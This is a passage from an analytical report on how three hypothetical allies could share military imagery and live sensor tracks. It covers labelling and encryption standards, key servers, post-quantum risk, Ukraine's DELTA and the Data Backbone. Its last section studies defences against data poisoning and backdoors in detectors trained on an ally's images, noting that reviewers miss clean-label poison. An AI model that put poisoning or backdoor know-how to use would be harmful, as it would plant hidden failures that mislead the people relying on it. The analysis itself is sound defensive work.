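A larger model could also reverse the choice. In a 30-day month, eight processors provide 5,760 hours of computing, and the detector uses about 56. A model needing 100 times as much computing would keep the host busy for almost the whole month. One needing 10,000 times as much would take the host nearly eight years, while 1,000 rented processors could finish in about 23 days. The allies would then have a strong reason to use an American cloud for the least sensitive images and keep the secret ones on their own machines.

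If war looked likely, a backup in B might be too close to the fighting, so the allies could send another encrypted copy to a distant partner or a commercial cloud and keep the keys at home. If a European supplier reached level 4 and matched the American software's performance, they would have reason to replace that software altogether, though they would still need someone else's chips.

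## Labelling and encrypting data so that its owner keeps control

If B and C keep the keys to their own images, A's staff can store those images but can't open them. Each ally can also decide who gets its keys and for what purpose, so A can use the same method to hold B and C to the draft terms.

### Protecting the network or protecting each image

Many military systems protect the network and trust everyone inside it. Under an arrangement called "system high", every user must hold a clearance for everything on the network. Hagemann and Klotz (2024), in *From System High to Zero Trust*, examine the NATO standard that countries use to exchange intelligence images and reports. Its designers, working in the early 2000s, assumed that the networks would be secure, so the standard did not require systems to check who was requesting an image and had no method for detecting altered ones. Many suppliers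 added their own access checks, but these may not work with each other. Hagemann and Klotz, who help maintain the standard, were developing and testing fixes in 2024.

Data-centric security attaches protection and access rules to each item. Suppose an intruder takes over the account of an analyst who normally opens 400 images a day. On a system-high network, the intruder can read all one million images in the pool. If every image has its own key, and the allies' key servers release at most 1,000 keys a day to one analyst, the intruder would need almost three years to read them all.

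NATO plans to move to data-centric security gradually. Its design for the Digital Backbone, which will link its networks with those of its members, starts with the network-centric model (NATO, 2024).

### What the standards cover

NATO's standardisation agreements, known as STANAGs, cover labelling and description. The Five Eyes countries have their own publication, ACP 240, which also covers encryption.

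| Standard | What it specifies | Use for one of A's images |
|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4774 | The format of a confidentiality label | "Confidential, releasable to B and C" |
| STANAG 4778 | Ways to bind a label or other metadata to an item | A signature that covers both the image and its label |
| STANAG 5636 | Descriptive metadata for searching | Date, place, file format and subject |
| ACP 240 | Data-centric sharing, using the Zero Trust Data Format | A package with the encrypted image, its access rules and its locked key |

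Descriptive metadata needs as much care as the images. NATO lets whoever produces an item decide how easily others can discover it. C would learn something about A's secret camera from a catalogue entry such as "infrared, night, drone at 9 kilometres", even if C could never open the image. A could hide these entries from C altogether.

### One image, from camera to analyst

Under the draft terms, B may view A's 540,000 ordinary images on the host, while C may use them only in approved training. One of those images would go through these steps:

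1. A's software writes a label containing the classification, the countries that may receive the image, and the national or NATO policy that defines these terms. Isode (2026), a British company that sells military messaging software, reproduces a real label from a NATO exercise in 2025. It was marked Secret and releasable to Australia, with a review date nine years later.
2. The software binds the label to the image. It computes a hash of the two together and signs it with a private key that only A holds. Anyone with A's public key can then check that the image and label belong together and that nobody has changed either. If someone adds a fourth country to the label, the signature no longer matches.
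3. The software encrypts the image with a new random key of 256 bits, which it uses for no other image.
4. It wraps that key, which means encrypting the key itself, using the public key of A's key server. Only the server's private key can unwrap it. Stormshield, a French security company, explains in its product documentation that this step needs no contact with the server.
5. The software packs the encrypted image together with a manifest, a small file that holds the wrapped key, the server's address and A's access rules. The manifest also ties the rules to the key, so that the server can detect any change to them. A then sends the package to the host.
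6. An analyst in B selects the image. Her software sends A's server the wrapped key, the rules and proof of her identity.
7. The server compares her attributes, such as her country, clearance and device, with A's rules. Sekiteri (2025), in *Open Standards That Support Zero Trust Implementation*, a report for a US defence information centre, describes how such systems divide the work. A "policy engine" makes and logs each decision, and an "enforcement point" opens or blocks the connection.
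8. If she passes, the server unwraps the key, encrypts it again for her software alone and sends it. She can now see the image, and A has a record of who opened it and when.

The server releases the key only if

clearance ≥ classification, and country ∈ R, and use ∈ U

where R is the set of countries on the label and U is the set of uses that A permits for that country. The allies would have to add U themselves, because "releasable to C" does not distinguish between viewing an image and training on it. They could include it in the label, since STANAG 4774 lets each policy define extra categories.

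Several key servers can also share control of one package under OpenTDF (2021), the open specification on which the Zero Trust Data Format builds. To require both A and B, the software picks a random number K<sub>A</sub> as long as the image's key K, and computes

K<sub>B</sub> = K ⊕ K<sub>A</sub>

The symbol ⊕ means flipping the bits of K wherever K<sub>A</sub> has a 1. A's server protects K<sub>A</sub> and B's protects K<sub>B</sub>. Each looks random on its own, but combining them with ⊕ gives K. This would suit the encrypted backup in B, which any two allies should be able to open. Each package there could hold three such pairs, one for A and B, one for A and C, and one for B and C. For A's secret images, the software would leave out the pair for B and C, so nobody could open them without A.

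### Three requests for A's images

Suppose the system receives three requests for the same image. Two are from analysts in B and C, both with Secret clearances, who want to view it, and the third is from an automated job that would train the common detector on it. The outcome depends on whether the image is ordinary or among the 60,000 from A's secret infrared camera.

| Request | Ordinary image | Secret infrared image |
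|---|---|---|
| Analyst in B asks to view it | Key released | Refused, because B may only train on it |
| Analyst in C asks to view it | Refused, because C may only train on it | Refused, because C is not on the label |
| Job asks to train the common detector on it | Key released | Refused, because only the secret detector may use it |

The analyst in C has a high enough clearance for the ordinary image, and her country is on the label, so a system that checked only clearance and country would let her see it.

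The training job has no nationality or clearance, so the allies have to give it other attributes. A could issue it a certificate that names the project, the host and the hash of the approved training program. If someone changes the program to save the pictures elsewhere, its hash will no longer match the certificate and the server will not release any keys.

Training also needs a lot of keys. If the job goes through A's 540,000 ordinary images 100 times and requests a key for each image every time, the server has to answer 54 million requests. It is easier to fetch each key once and keep it in memory, since 540,000 keys of 32 bytes take up only about 17 megabytes. But an intruder who copied those keys along with the encrypted files could read every image. A could also encrypt the images in groups of 1,000, which would need only 540 keys, but then withholding one image would mean withholding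 the other 999 in its group.

### How far NATO and the Five Eyes have converged

The Five Eyes' military communications board developed ACP 240 separately from NATO's standards, and until recently the two were diverging. A country in both groups might have had to buy two sets of software.

Kille (2026) reports in *Convergence of NATO & CCEB DCS Standards* that early in 2026 the Five Eyes board fully aligned its rules for labelling and access control with NATO's. The two groups met in May to discuss encryption, and a joint plan is emerging that includes a standard way for key servers in different countries to work together. Kille has an interest in the standards converging because he is the chief executive of Isode, which sells products that follow the NATO standards, but he is clear that the work on encryption is unfinished.

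A, B and C could therefore use common standards for the label and the access check today. There is no finished joint standard for wrapping and releasing keys, so they would do best to buy compatible servers and test them together.

Products also lag behind the labelling standards. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* dates from 2017, but Isode's 2026 paper still lists support for NATO labels as planned in several of its products.

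### What the trials have shown

NATO holds an annual exercise in Poland, CWIX, to test whether its members' systems work together. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), this year's exercise involved more than 4,000 people from 46 countries and over 30,000 tests. Some systems worked as intended, while others had problems that appeared only when engineers connected them to other countries' systems. NATO does not say how many of these problems involved labelling.

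*CWIX 2026* (Sommer, 2026), an account from the Swiss defence procurement office, reports that the Swiss team tested data labelling for the gateways that connect its armed forces' networks to others. The team expected to spend the following months analysing the results. CWIX is therefore good evidence that countries are working on labelling together, but it provides little evidence of how reliably labelling works.

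In 2025, a British aircraft carrier led a group of ships to the Indo-Pacific on Operation Highmast, accompanied by frigates from Spain, Norway and Canada. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon planned to test data-centric security on a live network during the voyage. Commander David Berry, who ran information warfare for the group, wrote during the deployment that the new system "already is proving its worth" for email, calls, chat and video at a secret level that partners could share. He also called it "in its infancy" (Berry (2025), in *Multinational Carrier Strike Group Acts as A Force for Stability*).

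Virtru's *Operation HIGHMAST Validates ACP 240* goes much further and declares the standard proven. Virtru is an American company that sells software based on the format. The article also reports that the commanders' biggest frustration was running older networks alongside the new system, which fits better with Berry's description of an early trial. Neither account gives error rates or describes training an AI model on the shared data.

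### Where the method fails

A signature can show that a label has not been altered, but not that it was correct in the first place. If A's operators mark 0.5% of the 60,000 secret images as ordinary, the common detector will train on 300 images it should not have used, and C will receive the weights. *Data-Centric Security*, a guide from the German supplier infodas, recommends quarantining unlabelled data, but that does not catch incorrect labels. Having the camera apply labels automatically would prevent most human errors, but one wrong setting would mislabel everything the camera recorded.

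National markings may not match. Suppose A has a level called Restricted and C has no equivalent. C can treat A's Restricted images as Confidential, which shuts out some of its own soldiers, or as unclassified, which exposes the images. Virtru's *Zero Trust Data Format (ZTDF)* promises automatic translation, but its example is an American "Top Secret" marking, which is easy to translate because Britain uses the same term. Special categories are harder. NATO uses the marking ATOMAL to restrict information to people cleared for atomic secrets, and a country with no such category has to refuse the item or drop the restriction. The allies should refuse any item whose marking has no agreed translation, even though this will sometimes delay a harmless image.

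A soldier at the front may have no link to the key server. Her device can still encrypt new images, because wrapping needs only the server's public key, but it cannot open images that others have encrypted. A could send keys in advance that expire after, say, 72 hours. If the enemy captured the device, it might be able to read images with those keys until the keys expired, or longer if it could defeat the expiry check. Guard posts should therefore be able to run the detector without requesting a key for every image.

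Once someone has opened an image, its owner cannot reliably take it back. If A falls out with B, A can tell its server to refuse B's future requests, which protects every image B hasn't opened. But B may have saved the images it did open, or its analysts may have photographed their screens, as American soldiers did in the exercise with Italy. A can at least use its log to count the images B has opened. If B has opened 12,000 of A's ordinary images, A can treat those as lost and the other 528,000 as safe from B's analysts, though not necessarily from B's training jobs.

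Labels also do not follow data into model weights. The training program reads decrypted pictures and writes a new file of numbers, and nothing in the image packages makes it label that file. The allies have to program it to do so. A sensible rule would give the weights the highest classification of any input, and only those countries that appear on every input's label. For the secret detector, which learns from images releasable to A and B as well as images releasable to all three, the result is

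{A, B} ∩ {A, B, C} = {A, B}

so C may not have the weights, as the draft terms require.

Sharing the common detector with C is harder to justify. *Security theory for data flow and access control* (2025) sets out a strict rule that data may move only if the destination may hold everything that could have reached the source. A's ordinary images have reached the common detector, and C may not hold those images, so the rule would also bar C from receiving the detector. The paper leaves it to security specialists to decide whether a given operation "moves data". The draft terms deal with the problem by requiring A to test the common detector before C receives it. A would then be making an exception to the rule based on its own judgement, which labels and keys cannot replace.

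### Data copied today and decrypted later

An intruder who copies A's packages can keep them until someone finds a way to break the encryption. Each package contains both the encrypted image and the wrapped key, so the intruder would not need to contact A's server. If A wrapped all 600,000 keys with the same public key, breaking that one key would open every image.

Most public-key encryption in use today relies on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody is known to have built one, but A has to plan for the years during which its images must stay secret. Suppose the infrared images must stay secret for 10 years, a suitable quantum computer appears in 12 years, and A takes four years to replace its encryption. Images that A wraps today will no longer need to be secret when the computer appears, but those it wraps in the third and fourth years still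 will. A therefore has two years to finish the change safely.

In its digital strategy of January 2026, NATO committed to speeding up the adoption of post-quantum cryptography but set no deadline. This type of cryptography uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The strategy is advisory for member countries until they join a shared network for NATO operations, when it becomes mandatory.

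Ordinary computers are also getting better at breaking RSA. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. This is easy for a small number such as 3,233, which is 53 × 61, but much harder for a large one. Researchers factored an 829-bit number in 2020. In September 2026, AI helped to factor an 896-bit number, which has 270 digits, without a quantum computer, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

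A standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number N with the usual method is

exp[1.923 (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>]

By this estimate, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times harder to factor than an 896-bit one. That margin is too small, and standard guidance already treats 1,024-bit keys as unsafe. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than an 896-bit one. A faster factoring method would change these figures, which is another reason not to rely on RSA for images that must stay secret for years.

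| Encryption | Use in A's packages | Effect of better factoring on ordinary computers | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Wrapping keys and signing labels | 1,024-bit keys are no longer safe | Broken |
| Elliptic curves | Wrapping keys and signing labels | None | Broken |
| AES with 256-bit keys | Encrypting the images | None | Weakened, but still strong |
| Post-quantum methods such as ML-KEM | Wrapping keys, in place of RSA or elliptic curves | None | Designed to resist it |

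Replacing the signatures is less urgent than protecting the wrapped keys. A forger who broke a signing key 12 years from now could create false labels from then on, but the broken key would not reveal old images. A could prevent most of the harm by switching to new signatures before then.

Small devices may be the hardest to change. OpenTDF has a compact version for equipment with little memory or bandwidth, and its public-key cryptography uses only elliptic curves. If A's cameras used this version, A would have to update or replace them.

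For stored images, A can unwrap the 600,000 keys and wrap them again with a post-quantum method. This means processing about 19 megabytes of keys instead of re-encrypting 60 gigabytes of images. Rewrapping the keys would not protect packages that an intruder has already copied, so A should wrap the keys to its secret images with the new method before it puts any of those images on the host.

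## Sharing live operational data between allied forces

A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers three kilometres in a minute, so a report of its position, unlike a training image, goes out of date almost at once. Allies sharing live data therefore have to agree on most of the rules before anything appears on the radar.

### From C's radar to B's interceptor

Suppose C's radar picks up a drone 20 kilometres from a base in B. The drone is flying straight at the base at 50 metres a second, so it will arrive in 400 seconds. Hills block B's own radar, but B has an interceptor ready. The warning has to pass through these steps, with illustrative delays:

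1. C's radar measures the distance, direction and height of each echo. A single echo could be a bird, so the software waits for three that fit one moving object and then opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and heading. With one sweep every four seconds, this takes 12 seconds.
2. The software converts the distance and direction into latitude and longitude. An operator checks a camera, perhaps with the shared detector, and marks the track "hostile drone". This takes 30 seconds.
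3. C decides whether B may see the track.
4. Software translates the track from C's format into a common one, sends it and translates it again into B's format. This takes two seconds.
5. B's software takes five seconds to check whether B is already following the same object.
6. B's commander decides to attack the drone and the crew launches the interceptor, which takes 60 seconds.
7. The interceptor needs another 60 seconds to reach the drone.

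Without the release decision in step 3, the chain takes 169 seconds. If C has approved this kind of track in advance, software can apply that approval in about a second, and the interceptor meets the drone 11.5 kilometres from the base. If an officer in C reviews each track and needs five minutes, the chain takes 469 seconds, and the drone hits the base 69 seconds before the interceptor could have reached the drone.

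The time from detecting a target to striking it on NATO's eastern flank has fallen to as little as three to five minutes, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American campaign group.

### Where a false track can enter

An enemy can create a false track by flying a decoy or transmitting signals that imitate an echo, without breaking into any computer. C's systems would then record and sign the track as usual.

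An intruder inside C's control system could add a track, delete one or change "hostile" to "friendly" before the software signs the data. B would see nothing unusual, because shared maps display whatever they receive. *From the Rubicon to the Cloud* (Carroll, 2026) describes a US Army exercise in which soldiers in California created position signals for 200 and then 500 imaginary drones, while commanders in Germany followed the scenario almost live. This was a planned test of the network, but it shows how easily a map can fill with aircraft that do not exist. Exercise tracks need a marking that every ally's software recognises.

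Converting data can also cause errors without any enemy action. If C's radar points one degree away from where the software assumes, a drone 15 kilometres from the radar appears about 260 metres from its true position. A two-second difference between clocks can add another 100 metres. If a converter reads 1,000 feet as 1,000 metres, B's interceptor will climb to more than three times the drone's height.

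Relayed tracks are harder to notice. Suppose C sends its track to both A and B, and A passes its copy on to B. B now has two reports of the drone and may think two radars have seen it. The draft terms make this mistake more likely because they remove the sensor's name from warnings. If C replaced the name with a random number that changes every day, B could tell that both reports came from the same sensor without learning which one.

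B can reduce the danger of false tracks by waiting for a second sensor, but it will miss more drones. If two sensors each detect 90% of drones independently, requiring both to detect a drone will catch 81% of them, while accepting a detection from either will catch 99%. B could warn its troops based on one track and require a second source, when there is time, before it uses a scarce interceptor.

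### DELTA and the decision to declassify

Ukraine has had to solve these problems during a war. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, written after almost three years of full-scale war, describes how Ukraine's DELTA system grew from a digital map that the volunteer group Aerorozvidka began building in 2016. The Defence Ministry took over DELTA in 2023. Centres in eight cities combine reports from drones, satellites, cameras, sensors and scouts, and soldiers and commanders see the results on phones, tablets and computers.

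At the time, Ukrainian forces were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, or about 20,000 a day. If officers had spent ten seconds deciding who could see each one, they would have needed 55 hours of work a day, and many of the objects would have moved before soldiers saw the data.

Ukraine declassified information about Russian positions to share it more widely, according to Major Ben Schiff, a US Army officer who observed DELTA in Ukraine. Russia already knows where its own soldiers are, but not which of them Ukraine has found or how. Russian commanders could still learn from a captured phone which units to move, but that information soon goes out of date. According to Shephard Media's *Ukraine taps into its citizens for ISTAR information*, DELTA's promoters argued that exaggerated fears about making data accessible were more dangerous than leaks.

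Although the positions were declassified, CSIS reports that DELTA gives each level of command different access, and that whoever provides a video stream decides who may watch it. Ukraine also developed a secure app platform that can wipe a lost phone remotely, although its use was voluntary. In February 2023, the government allowed DELTA to run in a cloud outside the country to protect it from Russian cyberattacks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023).

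To limit false entries, DELTA shows the source of each object, so a soldier who doubts a report can contact the person who made it. Armada International's *Delta Force* also describes strict verification of uploaded information. Neither account gives an error rate.

DELTA's stored records matter as well as its live map. Ukrainian engineers could find the Russian missiles' new dive altitude in under an hour because Ukraine had deployed hundreds of sensors and kept their data. A live map alone would have shown that more missiles were getting through, but not what had changed. This account comes from Schiff, and ABC News does not report how long it took to move the air defences or how many more missiles they stopped afterwards.

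DELTA can also exchange data with allied systems. By 2023 it had proved compatible with 15 systems from ten countries and able to use Link 16, the NATO data link that F-16 fighters carry. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) reports that the Ukrainian team tested five standards at NATO's 2024 CWIX exercise and showed that DELTA could exchange a full operational picture with allied systems.

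NATO troops encountered DELTA in a mock battle in Estonia in 2025. CEPA reports that ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought it to the exercise, which involved more than 16,000 troops, and that the drone forces eliminated two battalions in a day. The result impressed Western officers, but it does not show how much of the success came from the software and how much from the pilots' years of combat experience.

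### The Data Backbone

DELTA gave US Army engineers in Wiesbaden, Germany, the idea for the Data Backbone. It carries data from radars and other sensors on NATO's borders to military headquarters across Europe, and it can also send data to soldiers' devices. The system supports the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, a plan for stronger defences against Russia that General Christopher Donahue first announced in July 2025, according to Army Times (2025). (NATO's Digital Backbone is a separate programme.)

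Coalition forces first used the network in June 2026, when troops from Finland, Lithuania, Italy and other countries connected to it at a four-day event in Wiesbaden. Captain Bennett Hellman, a US Army engineer, told Stars and Stripes (2026) that within a week the team had taken in Lithuanian radar data and sent it to systems that Finnish platoon leaders would use. This transfer covered much of the route from C's radar to B's crew, but it did not involve a hostile drone or an interceptor.

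The older method, which participants compared to a telephone switchboard, needs a separate connection for every pair of systems that communicate, or up to 4,950 connections for 100 systems (100 × 99 / 2). With the Data Backbone, each system connects once to a common network, so 100 connections are enough. But a fault or an intruder in the common network could affect everyone, so B would still need another way to receive C's most urgent warnings.

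ABC News reports that engineers have tested the Data Backbone in controlled settings in Romania and Britain, but it gives no figures for delays, lost tracks or false tracks. A larger counter-drone trial took place in Romania in April 2026, with about 215 technical systems and participants from 21 countries. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Experimentation to Capability* (2026) does not mention the Data Backbone in its account of the trial, so the trial may not be connected to the Data Backbone tests.

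NATO's next test should be harder. In May 2026, Brigadier Chris Gent said that the alliance planned to pass targeting data between at least two countries by the end of the year, in a scenario where drones cross a border. He described the network as still "in design and development", according to Rozouvan in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*. The US Army and its allies aim for an initial counter-drone capability in 2027, according to Adamowski (2026) in *US Army officials want unique ‘data backbone’ to power NATO eastern defense*.

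The US Army maintains the software, including fixing faults and supplying security updates. Captain Andrew Hater, a data scientist on the project, told the Associated Press that "no one owns it and all allies can use it". The code is open source, so allies can contribute their own fixes and inspect it for hidden access, though they would also need to check that the installed program matched the code they had inspected. If the US stopped supporting the software, allies could keep it running, provided they had their own servers and engineers who knew the code.

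Hater also said that each country keeps sovereignty over its data and decides what to share. This is true only until the country sends something. C cannot take back a track that B's soldiers have seen, just as it cannot take back an image that B's analysts have opened.

The main doubt is what countries will agree to send. Colonel Teddy Kleisner, who oversees technology integration for the US Army in Europe, told the Associated Press that the Data Backbone is for unclassified data and that deciding what to declassify can take weeks. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Noah Sylvia of RUSI said the system could not "do much in an operational context" without declassification. Sylvia was also unsure about uptake, although NATO's armed forces support the idea. Kleisner said that all NATO countries had agreed to back the system, but this agreement commits them to very little. By late June, six countries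 had joined the United States on the network.

### NATO's programme and its deadlines

NATO also has its own, slower programme for sharing many kinds of data. In October 2024 it launched the Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem (ADSE), a set of connected data stores and catalogues through which members could find and use each other's data and AI models. NATO (2024) planned a pilot phase until the end of 2025, beginning with public and unclassified data on undersea infrastructure, geography, the information environment and activity at sea.

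A year later, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Digital Transformation* (2025) still described the first pilots as "planned by late 2025". They were now to focus on classified data, and NATO expected to complete the ecosystem by 2028. The change made the pilots more relevant to military operations but left less than three months to start them. NATO's next digital strategy appeared in January 2026, and its main text reports no results from the pilots. There is no public evidence that the ADSE has delivered anything on time, but this does not prove that the pilots failed, because NATO may keep the results of classified trials secret.

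| Announced | Plan | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | ADSE pilot phase, starting with public and unclassified data | End of 2025 |
| February 2025 | Allies exchange well-organised data through the ADSE | 2030 |
| October 2025 | Full development of the ADSE | 2028 |
| May 2026 | First cross-border test from sensor to weapon | End of 2026 |
| December 2026 | Initial counter-drone capability on the eastern flank | 2027 |

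The 2030 target comes from the Data Strategy that NATO's governing council approved in February 2025. Under the strategy, allies protect data at its source and apply the originator's rules. NATO describes the aim as balancing "the responsibility to share and the need-to-know", but the strategy does not specify how to resolve conflicts between the two. If C's radar tracks would help B but C considers them too sensitive to share, C's rule prevails.

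The Digital Strategy of January 2026 goes further on technical standards. It draws on Federated Mission Networking, a framework in which countries agree specifications in advance so they can connect their networks for an operation. The strategy's advice to members becomes mandatory once they join such a network for NATO consultations or NATO-led operations. If forces are assigned to NATO's top commander in Europe, the national systems they use must also meet the agreed specifications on a timetable set in advance.

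These obligations cover formats, security and connections, but they do not require anyone to release data, and the strategy promises to preserve "national data sovereignty". C could connect a compatible radar to a NATO network and still withhold every track.

### Is the obstacle technology or politics?

Many of the officials involved blame politics and procedure. Kleisner says the technology now works and the remaining difficulties are bureaucratic. Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said in November 2025 that "this is not a technical problem" and blamed culture, process and policy. Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025) reports his view that NATO already has enough sensors to track many air threats, but that their data sits in incompatible systems.

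Incompatible systems are also a technical problem, even if governments created it by buying them. The American armed services are adopting a common AI platform called Maven, and an article in Real Clear Defense (2026) argues that introducing it is easier than connecting existing sensors, each with its own data standards and security protocols. Connecting the systems of 32 countries will probably be harder than connecting those of one.

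Ukraine provides the best evidence that some barriers to sharing data are technical. CSIS reported that DELTA and Kropyva, another widely used battlefield system, were not fully integrated. Disagreement between allies cannot explain this, because Ukraine's forces answer to one government and have every reason to cooperate.

Two other cases suggest that the obstacle is political, because the equipment was ready before permission to share data was in place. American and Italian soldiers had identical phones and software but could not share their locations with each other. Kohanets reports in *NATO Builds Classified Cloud to Fuse Ukraine's Battlefield Data* that by November 2025 NATO had built a cloud for Ukraine's classified battlefield data, but planned to switch it on only after agreeing the final rules for sharing.

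Independent analysts also see a link between the two problems. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (2026) argues that NATO's main weakness is not a shortage of sensors. It favours shared cloud infrastructure that lets each country keep ownership of its data, and warns that without deliberate guidance, new defence spending could go into older systems and make the fragmentation worse. Governments that distrust the technology have a good reason to withhold data. A minister is more likely to approve automatic release if engineers can show that the software removes a sensor's name every time.

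For now, government permission seems to limit data sharing more than technology does, because the Data Backbone can already move more data than governments allow it to carry. That could change once they release more. Nobody has published results showing that the system works with thousands of sensors while an enemy jams the links and attacks the servers. Most claims that the technology works come from the people building it, so the planned cross-border test will provide better evidence.

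### Release rules for A, B and C

Weeks of deliberation do little harm if C approves whole categories of data in peacetime. The three allies could agree on rules like these, which software would then apply to each item:

| Data | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Position, height, speed and time of a hostile drone | All three allies | At once |
| Positions of an ally's own troops and drones | Allied units within 10 kilometres | At once, during joint operations only |
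| Camera image of a hostile drone | An ally that requests it to confirm a track | After its owner's approval |
| Name and location of the sensor | Nobody outside the country that owns it | Never |
| Recorded tracks | Approved analysts on the shared host | After 24 hours |

The allies should guard their own troops' positions more carefully than Ukraine guarded its data on Russian positions, because an enemy who stole the data would know where to aim. But B's crews need to know about A's nearby drones, or they may shoot them down. With the 10-kilometre limit, a captured phone reveals only the units around it.

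Old tracks should disappear from the live map. If C's link fails, its last report of a drone could stay on B's screens while the drone flies on. Removing any track after 30 seconds without an update would limit the error to about 1.5 kilometres for a drone flying at 50 metres a second. The map should also show that C's link has failed, so that B's soldiers do not take an empty screen to mean that there are no drones.

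A large collection of old tracks can be more sensitive than any single live track. If C's radar records 50,000 tracks in a year and none is below 100 metres in a certain valley, an enemy who steals the collection has found a safe route through the valley. But B's engineers would need these records to notice a change in the enemy's tactics, as Ukraine's engineers did. If the records stay on the host, B's engineers could analyse them there and take home only the result, such as a new dive altitude, while C checks that the result does not reveal the gap in its radar coverage.

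## Checking an ally's data before training on it

C has delivered its 100,000 images to the host in A, and the allies must decide whether to train on them. Only C's people saw the images being recorded and labelled, so A and B need checks that do not depend on trusting C.

### What the joint guidance covers

*AI Data Security*, which NSA published in May 2025, comes closest to a shared rulebook. NSA wrote it with two other American agencies, CISA and the FBI, and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Canada, the fifth member of the Five Eyes, was not a co-author.

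The guidance covers three risk areas. One is the data supply chain, meaning data and models that come from someone else. Another is maliciously modified data. The third is data drift, which happens when the data a system meets in use stops resembling its training data. Its ten practices are:

1. Use reliable sources and record provenance, meaning where data came from and every change made to it.
2. Check that data has not changed in storage or transit.
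3. Sign the original data and every revision.
4. Process data on trusted machines.
5. Classify data and restrict access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Some of the agencies' advice needs care. They suggest that a gradual change in a model's performance is probably drift, while an abrupt one is more likely an attack. But a first snowfall or a new enemy drone can change the images overnight, and an attacker can add a few bad images each week. The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, although later experiments found that this may not weaken a backdoor and can strengthen it.

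The guidance addresses individual organisations and sets out no procedure for an alliance, so A, B and C have to decide for themselves who may inspect whose images and who settles disagreements. It describes filtering out bad data as "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe exact methods for it.

### Seven checks in order

The allies could turn this advice into the following procedure. The quick checks come first, because there is no point in training a trial model on images that fail a signature check.

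| Step | What the allies do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the source | Call C's data officer on a known number and compare the batch number, image count and signing key | A dishonest insider in C, or a supplier who deceived C |
| 2. Verify hashes and signatures | Recompute every hash and check it against C's signature | Anything false that C signed |
| 3. Read the provenance log | Look for gaps, unexplained edits and bursts of relabelling | False entries, and changes before the first entry |
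| 4. Compare labels with a trusted sample | Relabel some of the images without seeing C's labels | Bad images outside the sample, and altered pictures with correct labels |
| 5. Screen for anomalies | Have software flag unusual images | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| 6. Train trial models | Train with and without C's images and compare the results | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the test images |
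| 7. Admit or quarantine | Admit what passes and hold the rest for investigation | Any fault that the first six steps missed |

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A toy example shows how a hash works. An image has four pixels with brightness values of 12, 200, 45 and 7. The toy hash multiplies each value by its position, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97:

(1 × 12 + 2 × 200 + 3 × 45 + 4 × 7) mod 97 = 575 mod 97 = 90

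If someone changes the 45 to 46, the total becomes 578 and the hash becomes 93. This hash has only 97 possible values, so a forger could easily find another picture with a hash of 90. SHA-256, a hash commonly used in practice, has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A hash does not show who computed it. An intruder who replaces both an image and the hash stored beside it leaves a pair that matches. A digital signature prevents this, because only the holder of a private key can produce it. In a toy version of RSA, C's public key is the pair of numbers 3,233 and 17, and its private key is 413. C signs the hash by computing

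90<sup>413</sup> mod 3,233 = 2,339

B checks the signature using only the public key:

2,339<sup>17</sup> mod 3,233 = 90

B then hashes the image it received. If the result is also 90, the image is the one C signed. If it is 93, someone has changed the image. Real keys are much longer, and the NSA recommends signatures that resist quantum computers, which use different mathematics but let B make the same kind of check.

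A valid signature shows who signed the image and that it has not changed since, but not that the image was genuine and correctly labelled when it was signed. If C's labelling company marked 250 drone images as birds before C signed the batch, all 250 signatures will be valid.

The provenance log covers part of the period before the data was signed. The guidance recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them. Each entry can include the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks every link after it. If an engineer permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version gets its own entry. The training software should check the database's certificate before each run and stop if the check fails. Banerjee and Aarne add that changing a dataset should require more than one person's approval.

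An analyst reading C's log might find that one account changed 250 labels from "drone" to "bird" between two and three in the morning. This could be an honest correction, but C should be able to explain it. If the labeller had falsely entered "bird" the first time, the log would show only 250 ordinary entries. The log also wouldn't reveal that the enemy had staged a scene for C's cameras.

### Auditing a sample of the labels

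To check the labels, analysts from A and B can label a random sample of C's images without seeing C's answers, then compare the two sets. If k of a country's N images are bad and the analysts check n of them, the chance of finding at least one bad image is

1 − (1 − k/N)<sup>n</sup>

This assumes that the analysts recognise every bad image they see. With 250 bad images, the chances are:

| Where the bad images are | Images checked | Chance of finding at least one |
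|---|---|---|
| A's 600,000 | 1,000 from A | 34% |
| B's 300,000 | 1,000 from B | 57% |
| C's 100,000 | 1,000 from C | 92% |
| Anywhere in the pool of a million | 3,000 from the mixed pool | 53% |

Checking 1,000 images from each country takes as much work as checking 3,000 from the mixed pool, and is much better at finding bad images in C's share but worse at finding them in A's. Checking 1% of each country's images gives a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 250 bad images, wherever they are. That is 10,000 images, or about 28 hours of work at ten seconds each. Finding two or three bad images would be enough to justify a full search, but the rest would still be in the data.

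Random sampling is a poor way to check pictures of rare drones. If the pool holds only 300 pictures of one type, an analyst can check them all in 50 minutes, at 10 seconds each.

Human reviewers also miss poisoned data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested 48 professionals from three labelling companies on sets of 1,000 small images, a tenth of them poisoned. The reviewers caught about 92% of the images that were only mislabelled. They missed over 86% of the images that the attacker had altered but left correctly labelled, which is close to guessing. On average, they flagged about 9% of the clean images.

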